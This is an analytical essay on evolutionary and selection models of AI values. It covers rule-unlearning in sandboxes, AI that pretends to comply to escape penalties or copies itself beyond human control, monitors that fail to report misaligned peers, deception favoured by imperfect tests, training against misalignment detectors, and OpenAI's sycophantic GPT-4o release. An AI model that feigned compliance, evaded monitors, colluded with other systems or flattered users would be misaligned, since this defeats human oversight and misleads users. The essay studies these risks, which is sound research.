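With selection alone, which Lo and Zhao call Darwinian, no lineage changes its behaviour. The well-adapted lineage gains share because its growth rate is higher by Δ, the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. The old lineage's share is eventually multiplied by about e^(−Δ) each generation. The population's regret depends on the square of the remaining gap, so it falls at a long-run rate of 2Δ.

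With inherited learning, or Lamarckian evolution, the old lineage also closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap in each generation and passes the improvement on. Regret then falls at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ). Selection continues, but it has less to work on as the lineages become alike. Learning has the higher long-run rate when:

> λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

When p moves from 0.40 to 0.60, the threshold is about 0.078, so learning is faster than selection in the long run if it closes at least 8% of the gap per generation.

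In the third mechanism, agent-directed evolution, the old lineage also produces several variants of itself. Each closes a random fraction of the gap, up to some maximum, and an evaluator keeps the best one, which then learns as before. More variants always speed up adaptation, but if the maximum is below 100%, the total gain from adding them is limited.

Lo and Zhao simulated the move from 0.40 to 0.60 in 200,000 runs. The well-adapted lineage started as 1 in 10,000 of the population, λ was 0.10, and a variant could close at most half the gap.

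| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Generations until 10% of initial regret remained | Generations until 1% remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.162 | 125 | 145 |
| Inherited learning | 0.211 | 11 | 22 |
| Learning and search, one variant | 0.824 | 3.4 | 6.2 |

Ten variants instead of one reduced the last figure only from 6.2 to 3.9.

### The seed penalty

Selection and learning have fairly similar long-run rates, but learning reached the 1% mark more than six times as fast. Most of selection's delay came at the start, because a rare type has to multiply for many generations before it noticeably changes the average. Lo and Zhao call this delay the "seed penalty". In their simulation, the favoured lineage would need about 114 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population, and each further tenfold cut in its starting share would add about 28 generations. If the starting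 share is zero, selection can't begin, because the model has no mutation. Learning has no seed penalty, since the old lineage can improve even if none of its members started with the right behaviour.

The penalty matters less for systems that are already common. The lax accounting model began with 20% of the work, and at the simulated growth advantage it would reach half in about 17 generations. A developer can avoid the penalty by replacing a model for every customer at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Instant.

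Slow learning can make a population adapt more slowly than it would with no learning at all. With λ at 0.01, the population needed 223 generations to reach the 1% mark, compared with 145 under selection alone. The old lineage improved just enough to avoid being replaced, so the population closed the gap only as fast as that lineage learned. In a market, an assistant that adapts a little each month could hold off a better-adapted rival in the same way.

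These comparisons assume one round of learning for each round of selection, but commercial AI may learn far more often than customers reconsider their supplier. If customers choose once a month, an assistant that closes 1% of the remaining gap each day closes about 26% of it in the 30 days between choices, well above the 8% threshold.

### Learning that copies do not inherit

Learning can affect selection even if copies inherit none of what their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and biologists call it the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated it with organisms whose neural networks had 20 possible connections. Only one complete wiring pattern improved fitness. Each gene either set one connection correctly, set it incorrectly or left it open, and organisms learned by trying random settings for the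 open connections.

Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections was no fitter than one with none, so selection could not favor partly correct organisms. With learning, an organism whose fixed connections were all correct could find the remaining settings during its life, and the sooner it found them, the fitter it was. According to *How to Shift Bias*, average fitness with learning reached about 11.6 out of a possible 20 after 50 generations, compared with an expected value of about 1 without it.

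Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that the original simulation showed only that the ability to learn spreads. Baldwin's idea also requires the learned behaviour to become innate, and many connections were still open to learning when the simulation ended. They therefore ran the model until every organism was genetically identical. With learning, the fully innate solution took over in about 17% of runs; without learning, they estimate its chance at about 1 in 10 million. But when learning was very easy, the innate solution took over less often, because organisms that learned the answer quickly were almost as fit as those born with it.

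A company that copies its most successful assistants without their notes could produce a Baldwin effect, but the effect is probably less important for AI than for animals. Hinton and Nowlan point out that passing on a learned trait through genes would require working out which genetic changes produce it, which is generally very hard. A company can pass on what an assistant has learned by copying its notes or trained weights.

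### Learning towards the wrong target

In the models so far, learning always moves behaviour towards what makes a lineage grow. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that rewards some other behaviour. The learning lineage then approaches the evaluator's target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and its measured performance keeps improving. However, its true regret settles above zero, and producing more variants only makes it reach that level sooner.

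Selection on real outcomes eventually corrects the population, because the lineage that kept the growth-optimal behaviour outgrows the one that followed the evaluator. Small errors take much longer to correct than large ones. Suppose the optimum is 0.60 and the correct lineage starts at 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator's target is 0.55, the correct lineage needs about 1,800 generations to reach half the population. If the target is 0.30, it needs only about 50.

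"Correct" again means only growth-optimal. If a developer trains its accounting assistant to be strict and loses customers to a laxer rival, the developer had the wrong target in the model's terms, and the rival's spread corrects it. The theorem describes a conflict between what a trainer rewards and what people copy, and either side could protect the public.

### Rules of conduct as learned behaviour

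Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply the same framework to agents that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and following a rule, such as when a user asks an assistant to share a confidential document. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in 20%. A copy that always finishes the task succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does so, the lineage disappears in the first generation that rewards the rule, which arrives after five generations on average. The fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

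Success in a "sandbox", a test environment that scores only task completion, is a poor guide to success elsewhere. The lineage that always finishes the task grows fastest in the sandbox but dies out soon after it enters an environment that sometimes rewards following the rule.

A designer could instead give the agent fixed weights for the value of the task and the importance of the rule. If the agent gives any weight to the task's value, a valuable enough task will make it almost certain to break the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. If it gives none, it finishes tasks at most half the time and loses growth where people usually want tasks finished. The weights are the same everywhere, so the agent can't treat one rule as absolute and another as negotiable.

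A learning agent can, because it keeps a separate count for each situation. In the simplest version:

> chance of finishing the task = (1 + times the task earned the reward) / (2 + times the situation arose)

With enough experience, this approaches the frequency with which the environment rewards the task. Brennan and colleagues call the process "socialization" when people supply the rewards. They compared the learner with a policy using the best fixed weights across 144 situations. In 60 of these, the task was forbidden, meaning that people never rewarded it. The fixed policy's regret stayed at 0.074. The learner's regret fell below that after about 1,260 generations, or about 9 encounters with each situation, and reached 0.005 after 20,000 generations. Even then, the learner performed the task more often than the fixed policy did in 20 of the 60 forbidden situations.

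Brennan and colleagues prove that the counting formula also describes the average behaviour of a population in which no agent learns. This population contains many lineages whose fixed chances of finishing the task are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and selection changes only their shares of the population. After eight rewards in a row for keeping the rule, both this population and the one that learns would finish the task 10% of the time, so data on average behaviour could not distinguish them. Freezing every agent would halt further change in the population that learns but have no effect on the other.

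### How agents unlearn a rule

Suppose a learning agent has had 100 chances to break a rule and was rewarded each time for keeping it. Its developer then trains it further in a sandbox that rewards only finishing the task. After 100 encounters with the same situation in the sandbox, the agent will break the rule half the time, but the first violation is likely to come much sooner. The last column assumes that someone checks one copy's decision at each encounter.

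| Earlier encounters that rewarded the rule | Sandbox encounters until the agent breaks the rule half the time | Sandbox encounters until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

A hundredfold increase in good experience delays the first violation less than tenfold. The first violation also comes sooner when more copies act at once. With 1,000 earlier encounters, the median first violation under the same formula is at the 37th encounter for a single agent and at the fourth for 100 copies. An agent can therefore seem to have learned a rule thoroughly and still break it early in retraining.

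The protection also depends on the agent remembering all its experience. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that moves 10% of the way towards the latest reward after each encounter, so older experience counts for less. Seven sandbox encounters are enough to make it break the rule half the time, however much good experience it had before. Such an agent recovers quickly from bad training and can follow changes in what people want, but it keeps a rule only if people go on rewarding it.

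### When to prohibit an action outright

The counting agent never completely stops breaking a rule. Over 139 encounters with a forbidden situation, it breaks the rule 4.5 times on average. If its designer starts it with the equivalent of 10,000 rewards for keeping the rule, the average falls to 0.014. A hard prohibition reduces the average to zero by making the action unavailable. If one violation would lead a regulator to shut down every copy, only the prohibition guarantees survival.

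In the model, prohibitions are dangerous when the designer is wrong about what people reward. If people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, the lineage lasts only 20 encounters on average. A strong starting belief is almost as risky for a deployment of 100 copies. Such a deployment has about a 0.1% chance of surviving 139 encounters, compared with 92% if the copies start without that belief.

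But these losses are so severe only because the model removes every copy that refuses a rewarded task. In an appendix, Brennan and colleagues let such copies keep half their offspring. Always refusing then gives the fastest growth whenever the environment rewards the task at most half the time. This version is closer to commercial AI, since customers often tolerate an occasional refusal, and it makes a stronger case for hard prohibitions than the main model does. Accounting software that rejected past dates would count as such a prohibition, but an instruction such as "never backdate an invoice" would count only if the agent always followed it.

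### Tests on small neural networks

Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks in the same 144 situations to see whether they would behave like the counting agent. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others learned by REINFORCE, a standard method that strengthens those of a network's own actions that earn rewards. Some trained only on the latest observation, while others used replay, repeatedly revisiting their whole history.

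The predicting network with replay behaved most like the counting agent. After about 139 encounters with each situation and then 21 in a sandbox, it broke the rule in forbidden situations 12% of the time, compared with 13% for the counting agent. Predicting networks without replay broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 sandbox encounters.

The REINFORCE network with replay was poorly adapted as measured by growth regret, because it almost always chose whichever action earned rewards more often. Yet it kept the rule almost perfectly throughout the sandbox phase, since doing so was still rewarded in most of the history it replayed. This made it the safest network for anyone relying on the rule in those situations. But when the researchers doubled the task's value, taking it beyond the training range, the network's chance of breaking the rule rose to 69%.

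These results support the idea that the training target and keeping old data both affect how long a rule lasts. They are weak evidence about large language models, which learn from far more varied material. Brennan and colleagues propose testing whether the pattern holds in an open-weight model.

### Assumptions that fail for commercial AI

Both papers simplify the market heavily, and some of the simplifications affect their main results.

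| Assumption | Where it applies | Does it hold for commercial AI? |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome decides the fate of every copy | Both models | Sometimes, as when a platform bans a product, but customers mostly judge separately |
| An unrewarded action leaves no copies | Both models | Rarely, since most customers keep an assistant after one bad answer |
| The agent's actions don't affect what the environment rewards | Both models | Not if assistants influence customers or deceive evaluators |
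| No new types appear | Lo and Zhao | No, because developers keep releasing models |
| Learning closes a fixed share of the gap and always moves towards its target | Lo and Zhao | Doubtful, because training methods change and feedback is noisy |
| The agent recognises each situation and sees which action earned the reward | Brennan and colleagues | Often not, because harm may come to light late or never |

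New releases weaken the seed penalty because a favoured type that is absent today may arrive next month, perhaps with a large share from the start.

The assumption of a shared outcome matters even more. In the 80/20 example, it is the only reason the fastest-growing lineage includes copies that follow the rule. Brennan and colleagues calculate that if all copies share an outcome only half the time, and otherwise each has its own, the fastest-growing lineage finishes the task 88% of the time instead of 80%. If each copy always has its own outcome, the fastest-growing lineage finishes the task every time. An ordinary market is close to this last case, because thousands of customers each judge their own assistant, so selection there could favour breaking the rule more strongly than it does in the main model.

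Lenient punishment has a similar effect. Suppose an assistant that breaks the rule in a generation where keeping it is rewarded retains 20% of its copies, while one that refuses a rewarded task still retains none. Always finishing the task then becomes the growth-optimal policy again. Late discovery could make punishment even more lenient. An auditor may find a backdated invoice two years later, after the customer has renewed the contract and the developer has trained a successor on the satisfied customer's feedback.

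## Models of which values selection favours

If no deployed system can learn, a lax accounting assistant becomes more common only when people copy or keep it more than its rivals. That depends on how people respond to AI and how well they can judge it. Brennan and colleagues leave both questions open, because their model specifies how often the environment rewards each action but not who judges the agent or by what criteria. Four other models from 2026 include some kind of judge, and in all of them mistakes in judging affect which systems spread.

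### Helpfulness as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AI that helps people even though helping leaves it fewer resources for copying itself. In their model, a copy of an AI can either do useful work for people, such as maintaining infrastructure, or be "self-directed" and spend all its resources on making more copies. Helping uses up a fraction c of those resources. All copies in a lineage inherit the same probability of helping, and nothing they experience changes it.

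Helping others puts a lineage at a disadvantage, which by itself would drive helpful lineages out. Their work may make people richer and better able to support AI, but rival lineages that contributed nothing benefit just as much. To survive, a helpful lineage needs some advantage that its rivals don't get.

Shared failures can provide one. Copies in a lineage have the same weights and often the same infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all. Suppose this happens with probability p in each generation (one cycle of training and deployment). People then restore some of the copies, preferring those that helped. If their accuracy is s, they restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

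| | Average copies after a shared failure | Average copies in a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | s × H + A | m × (1 − c) |
| Self-directed copy | (1 − s) × H + A | m |

Here m is a self-directed copy's normal growth factor, H is what a copy gains if people restore it, and A is what any copy can recover without them.

If people judge perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself, a lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure and then disappears. A lineage whose copies all help survives every failure but pays for it in every normal generation. A mixture can grow faster than either in the long run, so helpfulness works like insurance. The best share of helpful copies for the lineage's own growth is:

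> share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1)

A result below 0 means that no copies help, and a result above 1 means that all of them do. The term p/c is the value of being restored by people after a failure, which rises as failures become more common and falls as helping becomes more burdensome. The next term lowers the result to account for people mistakenly restoring self-directed copies, which then get this benefit without helping. The last term lowers it further to account for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

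Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. If judges are perfect and the lineage cannot restore itself, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of copies help. That share drops to about 15% if the judges are 95% accurate, and to zero if they are about 86% accurate. Even with perfect judges, the share reaches zero once the lineage's capacity to restore itself is about 20% of what people provide. Helpfulness can therefore disappear while AI still depends on people for most of its recovery.

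People can also reward helpful copies in normal times. If the reward makes up for what a copy loses by helping, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps, even if failures are rare. In this example, at 95% accuracy, a reward worth about 11% of a copy's normal growth would be enough. Ordinary commerce resembles this case more than the insurance case, since customers pay for good work every month.

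After an outage, however, the accounting firm's customers might be quickest to restore the assistant that backdated their invoices. Lo and Zhao assume that people's accuracy is never worse than a coin toss, but it could be worse when the harm falls on outsiders, and restoration would then favour the harmful copies.

The insurance also works best if copies in the same lineage behave differently. If they all take the same action in a given generation, the lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either full helpfulness or none. In the example with perfect judges, full helpfulness would then win only if the lineage's own restoration capacity were below about 0.6% of what people provide, instead of below 20%. Copies with identical weights may well act alike in the same situation, so this seriously weakens the case for insurance.

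### How the insurance can lapse

A lineage might use resources for its own recovery instead of helping people. In the example with 95% accuracy, each unit of resources used to help people yields nine times as much restoration as people give one copy. If a unit used for self-restoration yields more than that, selection abruptly replaces all helping with self-restoration. Growth in the number of AI copies can have a similar effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed total, the average help each copy receives from people falls as the number of copies grows, and what the lineage can do for itself matters more.

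People may also stop judging carefully. Finding out which systems helped takes effort, but everyone benefits from the more helpful AI that results, so careful judging is a public good. Lo and Zhao show that if the benefits are equally available to all, people who don't judge carefully do better and eventually replace those who do. Careful judges who keep some of the benefit for themselves can persist, but only if there are enough of them. In the example, if careful people judge perfectly and everyone else restores copies at random, more than 71% of people would have to be careful before selection favoured any helpfulness at all.

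Lo and Zhao treat careful judging as an inherited trait, which would change far too slowly to matter for today's AI. But firms face the same incentive to skimp on it, because a firm that audits its assistant's invoices bears the whole cost, while honest tax records benefit everyone. A publicly funded auditor could avoid this problem.

Selection can also favour some helpfulness, but too little to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao simulated AI that could recover on its own and a human population whose size depended on how much the AI helped. In 52% of 1,000 runs from the same starting point, the share of helpful AI became high enough to sustain the human population within ten human generations. In one pair of runs, people flourished in the run with five early AI failures but declined towards extinction in the run with one, because there the AI population grew faster than people's capacity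 to restore it.

### Penalties that favour pretence

While people control deployment, they can also restrict the copying of systems they judge self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such a restriction. In their example, evaluators misjudge 10% of ordinary copies, and a penalty of 0.3 means a copy judged self-directed loses 30% of its offspring. The table gives each type's growth relative to an unpenalised self-directed copy.

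| Type | Growth at penalty 0.1 | Growth at penalty 0.3 | Growth at penalty 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed, and risks the penalty | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant, at a cost of 10% | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Self-directed, but pays 15% to look compliant | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Pays 20% to copy itself beyond people's control | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Compliance grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Below that range, risking the penalty works better than complying. Above it, pretending to comply grows fastest, because evaluators mistakenly punish one in ten compliant copies but never catch the pretenders.

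Better judgment would help more than harsher punishment. If evaluators misjudged only 5% of copies, compliance would beat pretence even at the maximum penalty. But if pretence were less burdensome than real compliance, no penalty would make compliance win. These results depend on pretence always succeeding. If evaluators sometimes caught pretenders, a heavy penalty would also deter pretence.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) finds no upper limit on how much punishment is useful, because the paper's model has neither pretenders nor mistaken punishments. An aligned AI leaves people a share of its resources, a misaligned one keeps everything, and whichever keeps more spreads faster. Misaligned AI can therefore spread only if its expected punishment is smaller than the share aligned AI gives up. For example, if that share is 20%, and monitors catch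 half of the misaligned systems and take 60% of their resources, misaligned systems lose 30% on average and die out.

The result changes if the monitors come from the same AI population, since misaligned monitors don't report misaligned systems. In this example, misaligned AI still dies out if it starts as less than a third of the population, but takes over if it starts as more than a third. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population they watch. Mohseni also finds a public-good problem among AIs that care about people. When one AI gives to people, that satisfies the others too, so each has a reason to give less.

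### After control ends

Selection can reverse the effects of control if people stop penalising self-directed AI and no longer favour helpful copies in any other way. If helping reduces reproduction by 5% and failures are rare, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed copies falls by about 5% each generation. After 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao equate with one human generation, the ratio is about 8% of what it was.

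This assumes that some self-directed copies survived the period of control. If none did, the population could move only as far as the least helpful type still present. Eliminating a type therefore has a more lasting effect than making it rare.

Erosion is much slower if people keep preferring helpful copies after failures (targeted restoration). In an appendix, Lo and Zhao started with 101 equally common types, whose probabilities of helping ranged from 0 to 1. For 40 AI generations, people penalised self-directed actions by 30% and rewarded helpful copies in normal times. People then stopped both but continued targeted restoration, and the AI could not restore itself. Across three combinations of failure rate, cost and accuracy, the average type took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come within 0.05 of its long-run value. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is 12 to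 45 human generations, or at least three centuries.

During the first human generation, the average copy still helped at least 87% of the time in all three cases, but in the long run it helped only 48%, 38% and 20% of the time. Tests run soon after control ended would have greatly overestimated long-run helping. The simulation included no new types, and a developer that replaced its models could change the population much sooner.

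### Selection by an imperfect test

Pretence in these models is a strategy with its own penalty, but a test can also favour harmful traits simply because they score as well as good ones. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) gives each simulated model a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a test signal, which affects how well the model scores, and a true value, which measures the belief's effect on the world. Models with higher scores have more offspring, and in the simplest version the offspring are exact copies. True value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the test signal, ρ.

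Eicher ran the simulation 50 times at each setting. The mean true value of the final population rose from −0.028 at ρ = 0 to 0.398 at ρ = 1, while the share of "deceptive" beliefs, which score well but do harm, fell from 0.347 to zero. Test scores stayed at about 0.39 to 0.43 at every setting, so a developer looking only at the scores could not have distinguished a useless test (ρ = 0) from a perfect one (ρ = 1).

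At ρ = 0, a quarter of beliefs were deceptive before selection. Selection raised that share by keeping beliefs that scored well, half of which were harmful. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle faster. It had little effect on the final true value, which stayed between 0.174 and 0.227.

A second version drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, the final deceptive share was 0.318. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the final share counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including some from the neutral cluster. When the deceptive cluster supplied half of all beliefs, the final share was 0.553.

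Eicher then tried several remedies. Improving the evaluators, so that ρ rose over time, reduced the deceptive share by 0.044 but also lowered test scores. True value rose, but the gain was not quite statistically significant. Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060. Mutation, which randomly replaced some of an offspring's beliefs, produced the largest rise in test scores, but under a fixed test, mutation combined with stronger selection slightly lowered true value.

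Only the combination of better evaluators, changing tests and mutation clearly reduced deception while raising true value. The deceptive share fell by 0.087 and true value rose by 0.122, with no significant change in test scores. This is plausibly because better tests can favour better variants only if such variants exist, and mutation produces them. But Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so better evaluators and mutation might have worked as well without changing tests.

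In this simulation, the test decides which systems reproduce, so nothing outside it corrects a bad test. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, selection on real outcomes made that correction.

### AIs that design their successors

In Harris's model, AIs design their own successors, and fitness can fall. But Harris proves that selection pushes fitness towards a maximum if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the AI that produced it and only ever makes further copies of itself. Locked copies make selection more reliable because they preserve each gain in fitness, so almost the whole population ends up near the highest fitness that any reachable design can attain.

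Selection is a problem if fooling people raises fitness. Harris assumes that ability and deception add separately to fitness and that neither makes the other harder to design. If ability can add up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.1, only a system at the maximum of both can reach the highest fitness, 1.6. Selection therefore eventually pushes deception to its limit, even though deception adds little, and improvements in ability don't displace it. The result might not hold if deceptive designs were worse at real work, because more deception would then mean less ability.

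Harris suggests using performance on well-defined tasks, instead of human judgment, to decide which AIs reproduce. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but Harris accepts that AIs could still exploit flaws in the tasks. For example, an assistant scored on the number of invoices it completes would gain by backdating them. The proposal also fits poorly with Lo and Zhao's model, in which helpfulness spreads only because people recognise and reward it. An automatic score could replace their judgment only if it measured the help that people want.

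### Shared conclusions and unmeasured inputs

The models differ most in what makes a system spread and where new types come from.

| Model | What makes a system spread | Source of new types | How judges go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and Zhao | Its own copying, plus restoration and rewards from people | None | They misjudge some copies, and pretenders fool them |
| Mohseni | Resources it keeps after any punishment | Rare misaligned variants | They miss some misaligned systems |
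| Eicher | Its test score | None, or random changes to beliefs | Scores only partly track true value |
| Harris | Computing power that people give it | AIs design their successors | They reward deception |

In every model, a value spreads only if it causes the systems that have it to be copied more. Benefits to the public don't affect which values spread unless someone makes copying depend on them, and when the judges are imperfect, copying depends partly on how systems appear. Most of the results concern the direction of change, not its speed. The same is true of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which models 512 users who copy the AI choices of more successful peers.

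The direction of selection often depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Lo and Zhao have no record of failures that would disable every copy of a lineage unless someone restored it, so their failure rate is a guess. They drew 400,000 combinations of inputs from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured enough helpfulness for humans to survive in only 2.4% of them. When people also rewarded helpful copies with 20% of normal growth, the figure rose to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges, so they don't estimate the chance of a good outcome.

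We also don't know how much pretence disadvantages a real AI system, or how much deception adds to its sales. Eicher's ρ may be the hardest input to measure, because measuring it requires knowing the true value of many models as well as their test scores, and developers use tests because they can't observe true value directly.

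## How developers' choices filter values before release

Developers test candidate models before customers can choose between them. *Developer selection* means choosing which checkpoints, training runs or candidate models to keep, discard or release. Suppose the accounting assistant's developer trains a strict version and a lax one, then releases only the lax one because trial users rate it higher. Every customer gets the lax version, although no customer rejected the strict one and neither version changed after training.

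### From training run to launch

Developers make the first choices during training. A developer may try several mixtures of data and rewards and abandon the runs that go badly. Each remaining run produces a series of checkpoints that may behave differently, and the developer picks which to develop further.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company chose updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company tested many small training adjustments separately, combined them into one updated model, and then evaluated that model to decide whether to launch it. OpenAI released five major updates in the year after GPT-4o launched.

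OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding and conversation on each candidate. Staff experts also talked to it at length, in sessions they called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) were used more to track progress than to block a launch. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those for the existing version.

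A harmful trait can pass through developers' selection process if none of the tests that can block a launch measures it. If trial users like the trait, developers will be more likely to choose systems that have it.

Outsiders can rarely tell how strongly these choices shape values, because they would need data on the candidates that developers rejected. OpenAI's account names the kinds of change it combined but doesn't give the number of candidates, the A/B test results or the weight of each reward. The company's safety report on the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 compared them with the model they replaced but didn't show what else OpenAI could have released.

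Even evaluators with inside access can publish only part of what they learn. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, received extensive internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of that data, which includes benchmark scores for internal models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR was studying the speed of research, but a study of rejected models' values would need similar records and could meet the same obstacle.

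### Discarding a failed model or retraining it

When a candidate fails a test, the developer can discard it or train it further until it passes. Suppose 10 of a developer's 100 candidates are misaligned, meaning they have values the developer did not intend. For example, they might falsify records when they expect nobody to check. The test catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly rejects 5% of the 90 sound candidates, or 4.5 on average.

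If the developer discards every candidate that fails the test, 2 misaligned candidates remain among 87.5. If it instead retrains the 8 misaligned candidates that the test caught, the retraining might repair 4 and merely teach the other 4 to pass. In that case, 6 misaligned candidates would remain among 95.5.

| | Sound | Misaligned | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 90 | 10 | 10% |
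| After discarding failures | 85.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| After retraining | 89.5 | 6 | 6.3% |

The last row leaves out the 4.5 sound candidates that failed. If the developer retrained those as well and they passed, the misaligned share would be 6%.

Retraining still lowers the misaligned share from the original 10%, and it produces more sound candidates than discarding does. But it would have to repair about 7.8 of the 8 to match the misaligned share that discarding leaves. After retraining, the test can also no longer detect the 4 candidates that learned to pass it.

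*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) makes the general argument with more pessimistic numbers. In its example, only 10% of training attempts produce an aligned AI, and the test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones. A developer who discards each failure and starts again with another randomly chosen training idea will end up with an aligned AI 50% of the time, because 9% of attempts produce an aligned AI that passes and 9% produce a misaligned AI that passes.

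If the developer instead penalises failure during training, MacDermott expects the figure to be about 10%. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very close, in its weights, to a misaligned model that passes, so a slight adjustment would hide the fault without removing it. Unlike the 50%, which follows mathematically from the set-up, the 10% is a judgment about what training would do, as MacDermott acknowledges.

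MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a sentence works fairly well, but a poster that gives the sentence and offers £1,000,000 for a translation works badly, because anyone can look up the answer first.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, denies that either method is always better. The reply uses Bayes' rule in the form:

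> odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

In MacDermott's example, 10% of models are aligned before the test, and aligned models are nine times as likely to pass as misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Training on the test may make both kinds equally likely to pass, in which case passing is no longer evidence of alignment. But if the same training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%, the developer would still be more likely to release an aligned model than if it had used the test only as a check.

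According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to pass a test by faking good behaviour and its values may not have settled. Training on a test that a finished model could easily fool might therefore still improve the values of a model at that stage. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later piece on training against checks of a model's written reasoning, also argues that training against proxies for good behaviour can help produce it, and suggests that current language models are fairly well aligned in some important ways. That is encouraging, but models that had only learned to pass the tests would also look well aligned, at least on tests like those used in training.

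Discarding failed models also costs more. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of runs pass, so the developer needs 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes. At the $10 billion per run assumed in the reply, that would cost about $56 billion. A company facing that expense might release a model that had failed.

A further objection is that training attempts resemble one another, since the same people usually devise them using similar data. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of a developer's attempts would produce aligned AI and an even chance that none would. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt is still aligned with 50% probability. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a model that passes in either case, and that model will be aligned only about 35% of the time. Each failure is evidence that the whole approach may be bad. The reply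 therefore recommends using good tests to find out which training ideas to drop, instead of just training models until one passes.

MacDermott accepts that discarding models that fail a test can't make a hopeless approach work. If 1% of attempts produce aligned AI and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Developers also use earlier test results to decide what to try next, so repeated discarding can gradually fit their models to the test. But a pass-or-fail result gives them at most one bit of information per run, whereas training can adjust the weights against the test many times. Even after the replies, then, there is a good case for keeping at least one good test out of training, but not for avoiding training on tests altogether. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*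 notes that iterating or training against a detector is more useful the more robust the detector is.

### When user tests favoured a flatterer

Once several candidates have passed the test, a developer may release the one users like best, which can undo much of the test's effect. If each misaligned candidate in the worked example were three times as likely as each sound one to win a user test, the winner would be misaligned 6.6% of the time after the developer discarded failing candidates and 16.7% of the time after it retrained them.

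OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 came close to this. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into an additional training reward. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

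Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good and trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so one release decision could within days change the behaviour many of them encountered.

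OpenAI used user approval twice, first as a training reward and then to test the result. This is close to the situation MacDermott warns about. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well in an A/B test that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful. The experts' impressions were a more independent check because they had not been part of training, but OpenAI gave them too little weight.

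The case shows that a careful developer can release a model with worse values because its measurements of users' reactions look good. It doesn't prove that users prefer flattery, because the update changed several things at once and the trial users may have liked its fresher information. OpenAI also published no figures from the A/B test. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results are positive and the evidence against the model is hard to quantify.

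### Publishing the best of 27

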